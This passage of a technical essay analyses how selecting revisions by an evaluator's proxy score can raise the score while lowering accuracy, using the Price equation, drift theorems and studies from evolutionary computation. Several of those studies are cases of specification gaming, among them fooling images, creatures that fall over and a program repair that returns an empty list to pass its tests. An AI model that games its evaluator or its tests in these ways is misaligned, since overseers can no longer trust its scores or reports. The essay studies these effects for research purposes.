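Cov(*w*, *q*)/*w̄* = β · Cov(*w*, *s*)/*w̄* + Cov(*w*, *e*)/*w̄*

If the loop selects only by proxy score, and average accuracy lies on the line at every score, the last term averages zero. Selection then changes accuracy, on average, by β times the gain in proxy score.

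The formula is simplest if both quantities are in standard deviations, because β is then the correlation *r* between score and accuracy. Let *i* be the gain in the proxy score from selection, and *b* the revision bias in accuracy. The average change in accuracy per round is

Δ*q̄* = *r* · *i* + *b*

Suppose a loop keeps the highest-scoring of four revisions each round, and the reviser lowers accuracy by 0.1 standard deviations a round. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so *i* = 1.03. If the correlation between score and accuracy is −0.2, accuracy changes by −0.2 × 1.03 − 0.1, or about −0.31 standard deviations per round. If the correlation is +0.2, accuracy rises by about 0.11 per round. Over five identical rounds, accuracy would fall by about 1.5 standard deviations in the first case and rise by about 0.5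 in the second.

An imperfect proxy therefore does not have to lower accuracy. A correlation of 0.2 is weak, since the score then accounts for only 4% of the variance in accuracy, but it more than offsets the reviser's bias. The break-even correlation is 0.1/1.03, or about 0.10. At a correlation of zero, selection has no effect on accuracy, so only the reviser's bias affects it.

Producing more revisions per round strengthens selection, for better or worse:

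| Revisions per round | Gain in score | Change in accuracy, *r* = −0.2 | Change in accuracy, *r* = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.21 | +0.01 |
| 4 | 1.03 | −0.31 | +0.11 |
| 8 | 1.42 | −0.38 | +0.18 |
| 32 | 2.07 | −0.51 | +0.31 |

Each doubling of the number of revisions per round raises the score less than the one before, so reaching much higher scores usually requires running more rounds instead of producing more revisions in each.

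The relevant correlation is among revisions of the same version. An evaluator might agree well with experts on essays by strong and weak students but still be unable to rank four revisions of a single essay, which differ far less. Kim's evaluator had trouble ranking versions of the same table.

The straight-line relationship between score and accuracy is also an assumption. If very high scores usually result from weaknesses in the evaluator, accuracy may rise with the score over most of the range and drop at the top. A loop that picks the highest-scoring of 32 revisions selects these very high scores more often than one that picks the higher-scoring of two.

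### How much the next round inherits

Selection accumulates only if the advantage of the chosen version survives the next rewrite. Breeders express this in the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*² · *S*

*S* is how much the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation, *R* is the gain in their offspring, and *h*² is the heritability, the share of the parents' advantage that the offspring keep. The equation is a special case of Price's. Selection adds *S* and transmission subtracts (1 − *h*²)*S*, which leaves *R* = *h*²*S*.

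A reviser that copies most of the text word for word has a heritability close to 1. If it rewrites every sentence in its own style, much of what the evaluator liked may be lost. With a heritability of 0.8, the gain of 1.03 standard deviations shrinks to 0.82 by the next round. In the examples with four revisions, the fixed bias was the only source of loss.

Inheritance is easy to overlook. *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* (Altenberg, 1995) argues that the usual interpretation of the schema theorem, which many took to explain the power of genetic algorithms, relied on an unstated assumption that the fitness of parents and offspring is correlated. Price's theorem makes this assumption explicit. Researchers can test the assumption in a self-refinement loop by scoring the revisions of high-scoring and low-scoring versions and checking whether the difference in scores persists.

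### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose the score is accuracy plus an error, *s* = *q* + *e*, and that the two parts are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The score has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The best of four revisions scores 1.03 × 1.41 = 1.46 points above the average. Since β = 1/2, only half of that margin, 0.73 points, is accuracy. The rest is error, because a revision that the evaluator overrates is more likely to win.

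The chosen revision is better than the alternatives on average, but only by half as much as its score suggests. This is the mildest of the three outcomes, in which quality rises less than the score. It can happen even if the evaluator doesn't prefer polished text, because an evaluator whose errors are completely random will still overrate the revisions it chooses.

Selection lowers accuracy only if score and accuracy are negatively correlated. In this example, their covariance is Var(*q*) + Cov(*q*, *e*), so the evaluator must overrate the less accurate revisions by enough to outweigh the credit it gives for accuracy. This can happen when the evaluator uses fluency as a proxy and the edits that make a text smoother also tend to make it less accurate. If those edits have no bearing on accuracy, selection raises the score without lowering accuracy.

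Scoring the winning version a second time, independently, exposes errors that vary from one reading to the next, because the luck that raised its first score doesn't carry over. A stable preference for confident prose would go undetected because it would raise both scores equally.

When a score-gated loop scores each version once and remembers the result, errors that vary from one score to the next can raise the recorded score even when the text has not improved. Suppose ten revisions are all exactly as good as the first draft, but each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The gate keeps the highest of the 11 scores, which is on average 1.59 points above the true value. In later rounds, the gate may then reject a real improvement because its score contains a less favorable error than the recorded one.

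### The direction of a small step

Frank connects evolutionary theory, which usually describes a population of competitors, with machine learning, which often describes a single object changing in ways that raise its score. As the competing variants become more alike, the regression slopes in the selection term become gradients, which measure how fast a function changes in each direction.

Describe a text by its measurable features, such as *x*₁ for polish and *x*₂ for the number of claims with evidence behind them. Let *P*(*x*) be the proxy score and *Q*(*x*) the true quality. The gradient ∇*P* lists how much the proxy rises for a unit increase in each feature, and ∇*Q* does the same for quality. A small step η∇*P*, straight up the proxy, changes quality by approximately

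Δ*Q* ≈ η ∇*Q* · ∇*P*

where η sets the length of the step and the dot stands for the inner product. To compute it, multiply the two entries for each feature and add the results. The sum is positive if the two gradients point less than 90 degrees apart, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if they point further apart than that.

Suppose an evaluator gives 3 points for each unit of polish and 1 point for each unit of support, while true quality depends only on support. The gradient of the evaluator's score, the proxy, is (3, 1) and the gradient of quality is (0, 1), so their inner product is 1. A step along the proxy's gradient with η = 0.1 raises the proxy by about 1 point and quality by 0.1. If the evaluator instead deducts 1 point for each unit of support, perhaps because citations interrupt the prose, a step with the same η raises the proxy by the same amount but lowers quality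 by 0.1.

A loop can't step in whatever direction it likes, because it has to choose among the changes that the reviser proposes. Frank's equation takes account of this with a matrix *M*, which contains the variances and covariances of the features among the competing versions. The direction of change becomes *M*∇*P*, and the slope of accuracy on the proxy is

β = (∇*Q* · *M*∇*P*) / (∇*P* · *M*∇*P*)

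The next table is for the same evaluator, which gives 3 points for polish and 1 for support. It shows how much accuracy the text gains for each extra point of proxy score, depending on how the revisions vary.

| Variation among the revisions | Accuracy gained per point of score |
|---|---|
| Polish and support vary equally and independently | 0.10 |
| Support has only a hundredth of the variance of polish | 0.001 |
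| They vary equally, but polish tends to come at the expense of support (correlation −0.5) | −0.07 |

The evaluator is the same in every row and always gives some credit for support. In the middle row, the reviser changes little except wording, so the evaluator mostly rewards polish. In the last row, revisions become smoother by dropping evidence, and the evaluator's reward for polish outweighs the credit lost for support. Whether a proxy raises or lowers accuracy therefore depends on the reviser as well as the evaluator.

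The gradient argument holds only for small steps. Over a long path, either gradient can change direction, so revisions that follow the proxy may improve a text at first and damage it later.

### When the easy improvements run out

A first draft often has faults that any evaluator can see, such as a garbled sentence or an unanswered question. Fixing them raises both the score and the quality. Once they are fixed, later revisions differ mainly in ways the evaluator misjudges or can't check, so the correlation between score and accuracy may fall.

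To see how this works, write accuracy as *q* = *c* + *a* and the score as *s* = *c* + *p*. The shared part *c* covers the faults that the evaluator can recognise, *a* covers accuracy that only an outside check would reveal, and *p* is the evaluator's reward for polish. If the three parts vary independently, the correlation is

*r* = Var(*c*) / √[(Var(*c*) + Var(*a*)) · (Var(*c*) + Var(*p*))]

If each part has a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.5. With a revision bias of −0.1, keeping the best of four revisions then raises accuracy by about 0.41 standard deviations per round. If the loop fixes most of the visible faults and Var(*c*) falls to 0.1, the correlation drops to 0.09, just under the break-even point, and accuracy stops rising. This happens because the revisions now differ much less in the respects the evaluator can judge, even though its judgement is no worse than before.

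This would help explain why the translation model with the least accurate first drafts gained the most accuracy, and why the advice to rice farmers improved for three revisions before it deteriorated. Neither experiment measured the correlation between score and accuracy from round to round, so the explanation remains a conjecture. The decline is also not inevitable, because the shared variation can increase again if the reviser finds new evidence between rounds and the evaluator can recognise its value.

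### A steady bias against random steps

So far the changes have been averages, but a real text also moves at random from round to round. Let *b* be the average change per round and σ the standard deviation of the random part. After *t* rounds, the steady part has added up to *bt*. Since the variances of independent steps add, the random part has a standard deviation of σ√*t*. For the average of *N* independent texts, the steady part is still *bt*, but the random part shrinks to σ√(*t*/*N*). The two are equal when

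*t* = σ²/(*Nb*²)

With a bias of 0.1 per round and independent random steps of size 1, the accumulated bias equals the typical random variation after 100 rounds for a single text, but after one round for the average of 100 texts.

| Rounds | Steady part | Random part, one text | Random part, average of 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
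| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |

Someone who revises one document for five rounds will hardly notice a bias of this size. If the steps are normally distributed, about 41% of texts will have moved against the bias by then. But a company that puts thousands of documents through the same loop will shift their average by half a standard deviation.

The formula also shows what an experiment can detect. With 23 texts, as in Pan and colleagues' study, a bias of 0.1 per round would be hard to tell from chance after five rounds, because the steady part would be 0.5 and the random part of the average 0.47. With 476 texts and seven rounds, as in Kim's experiment with company tables, the same bias would be much easier to detect, because the steady part would be 0.7 and the random part 0.12.

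The steady part can grow linearly even when the steps aren't independent. Kötzing (2024), in *Theory of Stochastic Drift*, proves that if the expected step in a given direction is at least *b*, regardless of earlier steps, the expected total after *t* rounds is at least *bt*. If the variance of the steps is also limited, any shortfall below *bt* grows at most slightly faster than √*t* over a long run.

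Averaging over texts, by contrast, cancels errors only if they are independent. If the same evaluator judges all 100 texts on a day when the provider has changed the model, the resulting shift affects every text and averaging does not remove it. Researchers could then mistake a one-time shift for a lasting tendency.

Random steps also don't always cancel within a text. A rare word or a lone caveat can disappear by chance, and a reviser given only the latest version has no record of it. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* uses books by Doyle, Austen and Darwin to describe how its text generator loses rare words first. Each word's expected frequency can stay the same while the vocabulary shrinks. Measures such as the number of distinct words or surviving facts can therefore drift in one direction even if the underlying steps are unbiased.

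The total change can stop growing even if the bias continues. A certainty score can't exceed 1, and a reviser that keeps pulling texts towards its own prior, as in iterated learning, pulls harder the further they move from it. If the bias adds 0.1 in each round and the pull removes a fifth of the accumulated change, the total levels off at 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

### How long until the last hedge is gone?

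Drift theorems deal with a related question, how long a process takes to reach a given point. Drift here means the expected change in a single step. Jun He and Xin Yao introduced the approach to the study of evolutionary algorithms in *Drift analysis and average time complexity of evolutionary algorithms* (2001). They wanted to know when such an algorithm solves a problem in a reasonable time and when the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Earlier work had covered algorithms with one parent and one offspring, while He and Yao also allowed larger populations and recombination.

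The additive drift theorem is the best known result of this kind. Let *Xₜ* be the remaining distance to a target after *t* rounds, which is never negative, and let *T* be the first round in which the distance is zero. Suppose that until then the distance is expected to fall by at least δ > 0 per round, whatever has happened before:

E[*Xₜ* − *Xₜ*₊₁ | *X*₀, …, *Xₜ*] ≥ δ for all *t* < *T*

Then the expected time to reach the target satisfies

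E[*T*] ≤ E[*X*₀]/δ

The expected time also has a lower bound, E[*T*] ≥ E[*X*₀]/δ, if the distance is expected to fall by at most δ in each round and the average step size has a fixed limit. When the expected fall is exactly δ in every round, both bounds apply and the expected time is exactly E[*X*₀]/δ, as *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020) points out.

Lengler (2017), in *Drift Analysis*, gives a short proof of the upper bound:

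1. Let the process stop once it reaches zero. In each round, the average distance falls by at least δ times the probability that the process is still running, P(*T* > *t*).
2. Add up the rounds. The total fall is at least δ times the sum of these probabilities, and that sum is E[*T*].
3. The distance can't fall by more than it started with, so δ · E[*T*] ≤ E[*X*₀].

Suppose a paragraph has five hedges and loses a net average of 0.25 per round until none are left. It will lose the last one after 20 rounds on average, even if the reviser sometimes puts a hedge back.

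Only the average step matters for this result. Lengler notes that redistributing the steps cannot speed up or slow down a process with constant drift. If two documents lose accuracy at the same average rate, one a little every round and the other a lot on rare occasions, they will take equally long on average to lose it all. The occasional failures that Laban and colleagues found would therefore be as dangerous as gradual decay in the long run, though harder to predict. In Lengler's example, a process jumps from *n* straight to zero with probability 1/*n* in each round. It takes *n* rounds on average, but has about a 14% chance of taking more than twice that.

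The average time to reach an endpoint can also mislead when drift is weak. Lengler describes a gambler who starts with one dollar and wins or loses a dollar per game, losing with probability 1/2 + 1/*n*. The drift towards ruin is 2/*n* dollars per game, so the expected time to ruin is *n*/2 games, which grows without limit as *n* increases. Yet the gambler is ruined within 27 games at least 70% of the time, because a few very long runs raise the average.

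For hedges, a constant drift may be unrealistic, because a paragraph with more of them has more to lose. If the expected fall is at least δ*Xₜ*, a fixed share of what remains, the multiplicative drift theorem gives

E[*T*] ≤ (1 + ln E[*X*₀])/δ

provided that a nonzero distance is never less than 1. If each of five hedges has a 20% chance of disappearing in every round, the last will be gone within about 13 rounds on average. The additive theorem gives only a limit of 25 rounds, because it has to assume the slowest rate throughout, the one that applies when a single hedge is left.

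These theorems can fail when their conditions aren't met. Kötzing gives the example of a process that starts at 5 and falls by 2 in every round. It takes three rounds to reach zero or below, not 5/2, because it overshoots to −1, which violates the condition that the distance can't be negative.

Zhang, Hao and Huang (2010), in *A rigorous proof of a fundamental theorem in the drift analysis*, pointed out defects in one of the main theorems of the 2001 paper. But the additive theorem itself is well established. According to Lengler, mathematicians had proved it by 1976 and have rediscovered it several times since. It now also has a computer-checked proof, which Lehre (2026), in *Agentic Algorithm Design*, uses to verify the running times of search algorithms designed by language models.

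### Moving against the drift

Suppose a polished but inaccurate text could become accurate again only through several revisions that the evaluator scores as worse. Negative drift theorems cover processes like this, which have to move against their average tendency. If the drift points away from the target at a constant rate and large jumps are rare enough, the time needed to reach the target grows exponentially with the distance. With drift towards the target, the time grows in proportion to the distance, and with no drift it grows with the square of the distance. For example, a gambler who is equally likely to win or lose one coin in each game takes an average of 100 games to be 10 coins up or down.

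Kötzing gives a version with explicit numbers. If each step is smaller than *c* and the average step is at least ε in the wrong direction, the probability of covering a distance *n* within *m* rounds is at most

*m* · exp(−*n*ε/(2*c*²))

With *c* = 1 and ε = 0.1, the probability of covering a distance of 200 within 1,000 rounds is below 5%. For a distance of 20, the formula gives an upper bound of 368, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Negative drift theorems are most informative about long distances and long runs, so for a loop of five or ten rounds they indicate a tendency but don't provide a usable forecast.

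The condition on large jumps is essential. Oliveto and Witt (2012), in *Erratum*, showed that the original version of their widely used theorem was wrong because it required only that large jumps towards the target be rare. In their counterexample, a process starts at *n* and nearly always moves one step towards zero, but with probability e⁻ⁿ it jumps 2eⁿ steps away. On average it moves at least one step away from zero per round, yet it almost certainly reaches zero in *n* rounds. The corrected theorem requires large jumps in both directions to be rare.

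The same thing can happen with texts. If 99 documents each lose one point of accuracy and the hundredth gains 200, the average rises by about one point even though nearly every document gets worse. Because the average can move in the opposite direction from what a typical user will see, a study of directional drift should also report how many texts' scores rose and how many fell.

A strict gate makes drift even harder to reverse, because a single revision must both repair the text and score higher than the polished version. Negative drift theorems assume that such large jumps are rare. That assumption is reasonable for a reviser that changes a few words at a time, but not for one that returns to the sources and writes a new draft.

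Being closer to the target can be a disadvantage. In another of Kötzing's examples, a process two steps from its target moves to the target or to the intermediate state with equal probability. From the intermediate state, it reaches the target only one time in ten. Similarly, a draft with two obvious errors may be easier to correct than one with a single error hidden in good prose, but local selection would choose the draft with one error.

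## What happened when evolutionary algorithms optimised a substitute for fitness?

In an evolutionary algorithm, fitness is the score that determines which candidates survive and reproduce. This score usually captures only part of what its designers want, so they have already encountered many of the problems of critique-and-revise loops. Five cases come closest to a loop that rewards polish.

| What evolved | What the algorithm selected for | What people wanted | What accumulated | What helped |
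|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programs | Success at a task | A compact program that succeeds | Code with no effect | A length penalty recalculated every generation |
| Solutions scored by an approximate model | The model's estimate | High true fitness | Solutions that only the model rates highly | Measuring true fitness at intervals during the run |
| Solutions scored with random error | One noisy score | High true fitness | Overrated survivors | Re-scoring the survivor occasionally, or not at all |
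| Images | A classifier's confidence | Recognisable pictures | Telltale patterns, often repeated | Retraining, for one of two classifiers |
| Simulated creatures | Average speed over ten seconds | Walking | Tall bodies that fell over | Letting the body settle before measuring speed |

### Programs that grow without improving

Genetic programming evolves computer programs. Each program is a tree of instructions, and an operation called crossover makes a new one by replacing a branch of one parent with a branch of another. In the early 1990s, researchers noticed that after some generations the programs often began to grow rapidly without getting much better at their task. They call this bloat. Some growth is useful because the first programs are small and random, so the term covers only growth that brings little or no improvement in fitness.

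Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, evolved programs that steer a simulated ant along a trail of food. They compared runs with and without selection, and concluded that selection caused the programs to grow, an effect known as bloat. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) cites earlier work by Tackett in which programs grew in proportion to the strength of selection and did not bloat when the algorithm did not use fitness. Selection therefore caused bloat even though the fitness score did not reward length.

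Researchers have proposed several explanations for this and have not settled on one. Langdon and Poli argue that many more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour. Once improvements become rare, most new programs that survive only match the fitness of existing ones, and a random sample of equally fit programs consists mainly of long ones.

Another explanation is that code that never runs protects a program's offspring. A change to a working program usually makes it worse, but a change to code that never runs has no effect, so programs padded with such code are more likely to have offspring as good as themselves. Crossover may also make programs longer when it does no damage. Code without effect tends to sit in small branches, and replacing one of these with a branch of average size gives a longer program with the same fitness. Finally, crossover produces many tiny programs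 that can't solve anything, and selection raises the average length by discarding them.

Langdon and Poli's argument carries over to text most easily, since a fact that fits into one short sentence can also appear in many longer paragraphs. If the evaluator gives them all the same score, a loop that accepts ties might accumulate words. But a reviser doesn't sample texts at random, so the comparison is only suggestive. The protection argument fits less well, because it depends on competition between lines of descent, and most loops have a single current version. In later runs on the same ant trail, with a mutation that left length unchanged on average, populations bloated, but there was no bloat in hill climbers, which keep one program and try one variation at a time. Text can also grow for reasons that have no counterpart in genetic programming, such as critiques that call for more detail.

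### A penalty that cancels the growth

On average, crossover removes as much code as it inserts, so average length can change only through selection. Riccardo Poli's size equation expresses this as

E[μ(*t* + 1)] = Σ ℓ · *p*(ℓ, *t*)

where μ(*t*) is the average length in generation *t*, *p*(ℓ, *t*) is the probability that selection picks a program of length ℓ, and the sum runs over all lengths. It holds for crossover that treats the two parents alike. If the algorithm picks parents in proportion to their fitness *f*, the expected change in average length is

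E[Δμ] = Cov(ℓ, *f*)/*f̄*

This is the selection term of the Price equation, and the other term is zero. Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, used the connection to calculate a length penalty. Suppose each unit of length costs *c* points, so that selection acts on *f* − *c*ℓ. The covariance between length and the penalised score is Cov(ℓ, *f*) − *c* · Var(ℓ), which is zero if

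*c* = Cov(ℓ, *f*)/Var(ℓ)

Suppose that longer programs tend to score higher in a group of four. If the covariance between length and score is 27.5 and the variance of length is 125, the penalty is 27.5 / 125 = 0.22 points per instruction.

| Length | Fitness | Fitness after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 14 | 9.6 |
| 30 | 15 | 8.4 |
| 40 | 19 | 10.2 |

The penalty keeps the expected average length at 25, when it would otherwise rise to 26.8 in one generation. The longest program still scores highest because it does better than its length alone would predict, while the program with 30 instructions drops to last place because it does worse than predicted.

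The algorithm has to recalculate the penalty in every generation because the covariance and the variance both change. A fixed penalty is hard to set, because the programs still bloat if it is too small and end up tiny and useless if it is too large. With a hard limit on size, the population can fill up with programs just below the limit. By recalculating the penalty, Poli and McPhee could hold average size steady, or make it grow and shrink on a schedule.

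In a refinement loop, the same calculation could apply to any feature that a program can count, such as words or emphatic adverbs. It cancels only the selection effect, however. If the reviser also adds *b* words to whatever it rewrites, selection has to remove *b* words per round to compensate. With parents chosen in proportion to score, that requires

*c* = (Cov(ℓ, *f*) + *b* · *f̄*)/(Var(ℓ) + *b* · ℓ̄)

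For the four programs above, a reviser that added two units per round would raise the necessary penalty from 0.22 to 0.33. Such a penalty would have no effect in a loop that keeps every revision, because selection there doesn't depend on scores.

A simpler remedy, described in *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018), is to choose the smaller program when two have equal fitness. This might work for evaluators that often give tied scores, such as the one Kim tested on tables, but it would not prevent padding that the evaluator rewards.

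Length isn't always a fault, and *Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* (2011) describes a way to penalise it only when necessary. Symbolic regression evolves formulas to fit data, and a formula's fit to the training data can keep improving while its predictions for other data get worse. The method therefore tracks the correlation between fitness on the training data and fitness on a separate validation set. It lets formulas grow unless the correlation indicates overfitting, in which case it uses the penalty to shrink them. This reduced overfitting on two real datasets. A refinement loop could do something similar by having experts rate a few versions in each round, though a correlation based on so few ratings would be very uncertain.

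### False peaks in an approximate score

In bloat, the fitness score measures success at the task correctly but doesn't penalise length. Often, however, the score is only an estimate of fitness. Jin, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, gives two reasons for using an estimate. The true fitness may take too much computation, or nobody may be able to write it down as a formula. The second reason applies to the quality of writing.

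An approximate model can have a false optimum, a peak where the true fitness has none. Suppose an engineer simulates wings 1, 2 and 3 cm thick and finds that each extra centimetre improves performance by the same amount. A straight line through these results predicts that the thickest wing allowed, say 10 cm, will perform best. A search that relies on the line will choose that wing, even if it would barely fly. More simulations of wings between 1 and 3 cm thick might only confirm the line, but one at 10 cm would reveal the error.

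Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) tested evolution with a substitute model of fitness on two standard problems and found that it converged to the wrong solution when the model had false optima. They introduced two ways to bring in the true fitness, measuring it either for some candidates in every generation or for whole generations at intervals. They also proposed a framework for controlling these checks and updating the model during a run, aiming to reach the right solution with as little computation as possible.

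How often to check depends on the problem, because an accurate model needs few checks and a model with a false peak near the current candidates may need many. The checks also have to cover the candidates the search is currently finding, since those include the ones with inflated estimates. For the same reason, an evaluator that agrees with experts on ordinary first drafts may still be badly wrong about texts that have survived ten rounds of selection.

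Checks improve an engineer's model more than they improve a typical language-model evaluator. The engineer can add each new measurement to the model, which can flatten the false peak. An evaluator with fixed weights and a fixed prompt will make the same mistake on the next text, so a check can correct one document without improving the refinement loop.

### When a lucky score is worth keeping

When a score-gated loop stores the current version's score, it also keeps any lucky error in that score. Research on evolutionary algorithms suggests that scoring the current version again before comparing it with each revision can make the results worse, even though this seems the obvious remedy.

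Arnold and Beyer (2002), in *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment*, analysed a close counterpart of the score-gated loop:

1. The algorithm has one parent, a list of *n* numbers, and remembers its score.
2. It makes one offspring by adding a small random amount to each number.
3. It scores the offspring. The score is the true fitness plus a random error that averages zero.
4. The offspring replaces the parent only if its score is better.

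The true fitness depends on the squared distance from an ideal point. Because lucky scores persist, the average parent is overrated after a while, which Arnold and Beyer call overvaluation. If the mutations change nothing, overvaluation grows without limit, but more and more slowly. Otherwise, real improvements counteract it and it settles at a stable level.

They compared this algorithm with a version that scores the parent again in every round.

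| | Parent keeps its first score | Parent gets a new score every round |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting a very small change, with any noise | Near 0 | Near 50% |
| Behaviour as noise becomes overwhelming | Stops moving | Wanders at random |
| Expected progress per round under strong noise | Never negative | Negative unless the steps are very large |
| Scores needed per round | 1 | 2 |

Scores can still be useful when the noise is strong in this sense. With 40 numbers to adjust, re-scoring starts to cause losses over a wide range of step sizes when the typical error in a score is about 5% of the remaining squared distance.

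Overvaluation helps because a small apparent gain is often noise. An overrated parent raises the threshold for replacing it, so the algorithm takes fewer steps in the wrong direction. Kim required a similar margin before accepting a revised table, but here the margin arises without anyone setting it. The higher threshold also blocks some real improvements, and for this problem it ends up higher than ideal. Arnold and Beyer therefore suggest that re-scoring the parent occasionally may be better than doing it always or never.

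Overvaluation leads to stagnation, which can cause errors in any method that relies on the acceptance rate. Many such algorithms reduce the step size when they accept fewer than a fifth of the offspring. In one run of 2,000 rounds with 40 numbers, overvaluation lowered the acceptance rate, the rule kept shrinking the steps, and only two rounds after round 500 brought any real progress. A critique-and-revise loop that stops after several rejected revisions could similarly stop before the text is finished because the current draft received a lucky score.

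These results come from a simple, smooth problem with very many dimensions, though Arnold and Beyer found in experiments that they are a good approximation for finite numbers of dimensions too. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, proved something similar for a very different problem. The candidates are strings of *n* zeros and ones, and the fitness is the number of ones before the first zero. With probability *q*, the algorithm scores a copy of the string with one random bit flipped. If it flips one bit per round and never re-scores the parent, the expected number of rounds until it finds the best string and scores it correctly is at most

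(1 + *q*)*n*²/(1 − *q*)² + 3*q*/(2(1 − *q*))

For strings of 100 bits, this gives 10,000 rounds without noise and about 60,000 if half of all scores involve a flipped bit. Sudholt had earlier found that, with re-scoring, the time grows faster than any power of *n* once the noise rate exceeds the order of log(*n*)/*n*², a tiny fraction for long strings.

The proof shows why an inflated score does so little harm here. A string gets an inflated score only if the noise flips one particular bit, which happens with probability at most *q*/*n* per round. To recover, the algorithm has to flip that same bit for real and then score the result without noise, which takes *n*/(1 − *q*) rounds on average. The average delay is therefore at most *q*/(1 − *q*) rounds for each round that starts with a correct score, or one round at *q* = 0.5. With re-scoring, by contrast, noise can make a good parent look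 worse than a poor offspring in any round.

This doesn't hold for every algorithm. Antipov and Doerr cite an analysis in which an ant-colony method for finding short routes essentially could not solve problems with random travel times unless it re-scored its solutions. Producing more offspring per round also protects against noise, and *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) reports that a moderate number is enough.

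These proofs weaken the case for re-scoring the current version in every round of a critique-and-revise loop, at least when the scores are meant to guide the search, not to report how good the final text is. But the proofs assume that scoring errors are random, which a steady preference for confident prose is not. They also assume that variation sometimes produces a real improvement large enough to catch up with an inflated score.

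### Images that convinced only the classifier

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed how selection can exploit a systematic weakness. They evolved images to raise the confidence of two image classifiers. One was trained on the MNIST dataset to recognise handwritten digits. The other was trained on 1.3 million photographs from the ImageNet dataset to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. For each category, the algorithm kept the image that the classifier had scored with the highest confidence so far. At each step it randomly altered one of these images, and the new version replaced the stored image in any category where the classifier gave it a higher score.

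The researchers varied the images either by changing individual pixels or by using small networks that turn a pixel's position into a colour. These networks tend to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

| Classifier | Type of variation | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| Photographs | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
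| Photographs | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures, but most of the images looked like static or abstract designs. Many contained a distinctive feature of their category, such as red stitching on white for the "baseball", or the orange of the animal and the blue of the sea for the "starfish". Features were often repeated, and when the researchers deleted some of the copies, confidence usually fell a little. An evaluator that rewards each specific-looking detail in a text could encourage the same kind of repetition.

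Another experiment indicates that the problem came from selection rather than from how the images varied. On the website Picbreeder, people had evolved images from the same kind of pattern-producing networks by choosing the ones they liked. Their images included recognisable objects, and the photograph classifier often gave the images labels related to the labels people had chosen. The networks could therefore produce the kind of images the researchers wanted, but selecting for the classifier's confidence rarely produced them. The type of variation still mattered, since random changes to pixels mostly failed to fool the photograph classifier even with four times as many generations.

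Using other classifiers helped only partly. The researchers trained a second photograph classifier with the same design but a different random start. It gave about 64% of the images the same label as the original, but both classifiers were at least 99% confident for only 6%. Two classifiers with different designs gave the same label to about a fifth of the images. When the algorithm selected for the average confidence of three classifiers with different designs, that average still reached at least 90% in 231 of the 1,000 categories. As with the panel of language models that judged mathematics answers, adding evaluators made the task harder but did not remove the shared weakness.

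Nguyen and colleagues then retrained each classifier with the fooling images in a category of their own. This failed for digits, where new images still reached 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. It worked much better for photographs, where the median confidence for newly evolved images dropped from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained classifier had partly learned to recognise the method that produced the images, and it also put 45 of 70 recognisable images that people had made on Picbreeder into the fooling category. An evaluator trained to reject polished text with errors might similarly learn to reject polished text even when it is correct.

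The researchers' main explanation is that a classifier learns the boundaries between categories, not what a typical member looks like. An image can therefore be far from every real starfish and still fall deep inside the region the classifier labels starfish. The researchers suggest that a model that also estimates how likely an image is to occur could discount such images. That defence would be weaker against a language model's revisions, because they read like ordinary prose even when wrong.

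### One loophole after another

Researchers usually respond to a bad measure by correcting it and running the algorithm again. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such cases. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and rewarded their average speed over the ground. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and briefly reached a high speed by falling over, instead of learning to walk. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

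Correcting the measure once isn't always enough. Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jump, so he measured the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced motionless towers. Krcah then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground, and some creatures suddenly scored almost ten times as high. They had a heavy head on a long pole and toppled forward so that the foot of the pole swung into the air.

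Researchers used an evolutionary system called GenProg to fix a faulty sorting program, and tested whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. This case has a closer parallel in text, where removing claims can improve a score that only counts errors. The tests were an imperfect substitute for a correct program, but updating them or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to working repairs. Lehman and colleagues note that GenProg is often successful.

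A geological study by Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to infer underground structures from the echoes of explosions. The fitness score was a standard criterion in the field. The algorithm found structures that scored very well, but a specialist immediately rejected them as chaotic piles of rock that nobody with experience of seismic data could accept. The criterion had presumably worked well for the structures geologists would think of proposing, but the algorithm produced structures they would not have considered.

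These stories can't show how often substitutes fail, because the editors asked for surprises and chose 32 of the 90 submissions. In most of the stories, someone noticed the problem by watching the creature or looking at the output. A polished error in a text is harder to notice, so the correction may come later or not at all.

### Rewarding novelty instead

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who both contributed to that collection, proposed a more radical remedy called novelty search, which ignores the objective during the search. Each candidate's score depends on how much its behaviour differs from behaviour already seen:

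ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ dist(*x*, μᵢ)

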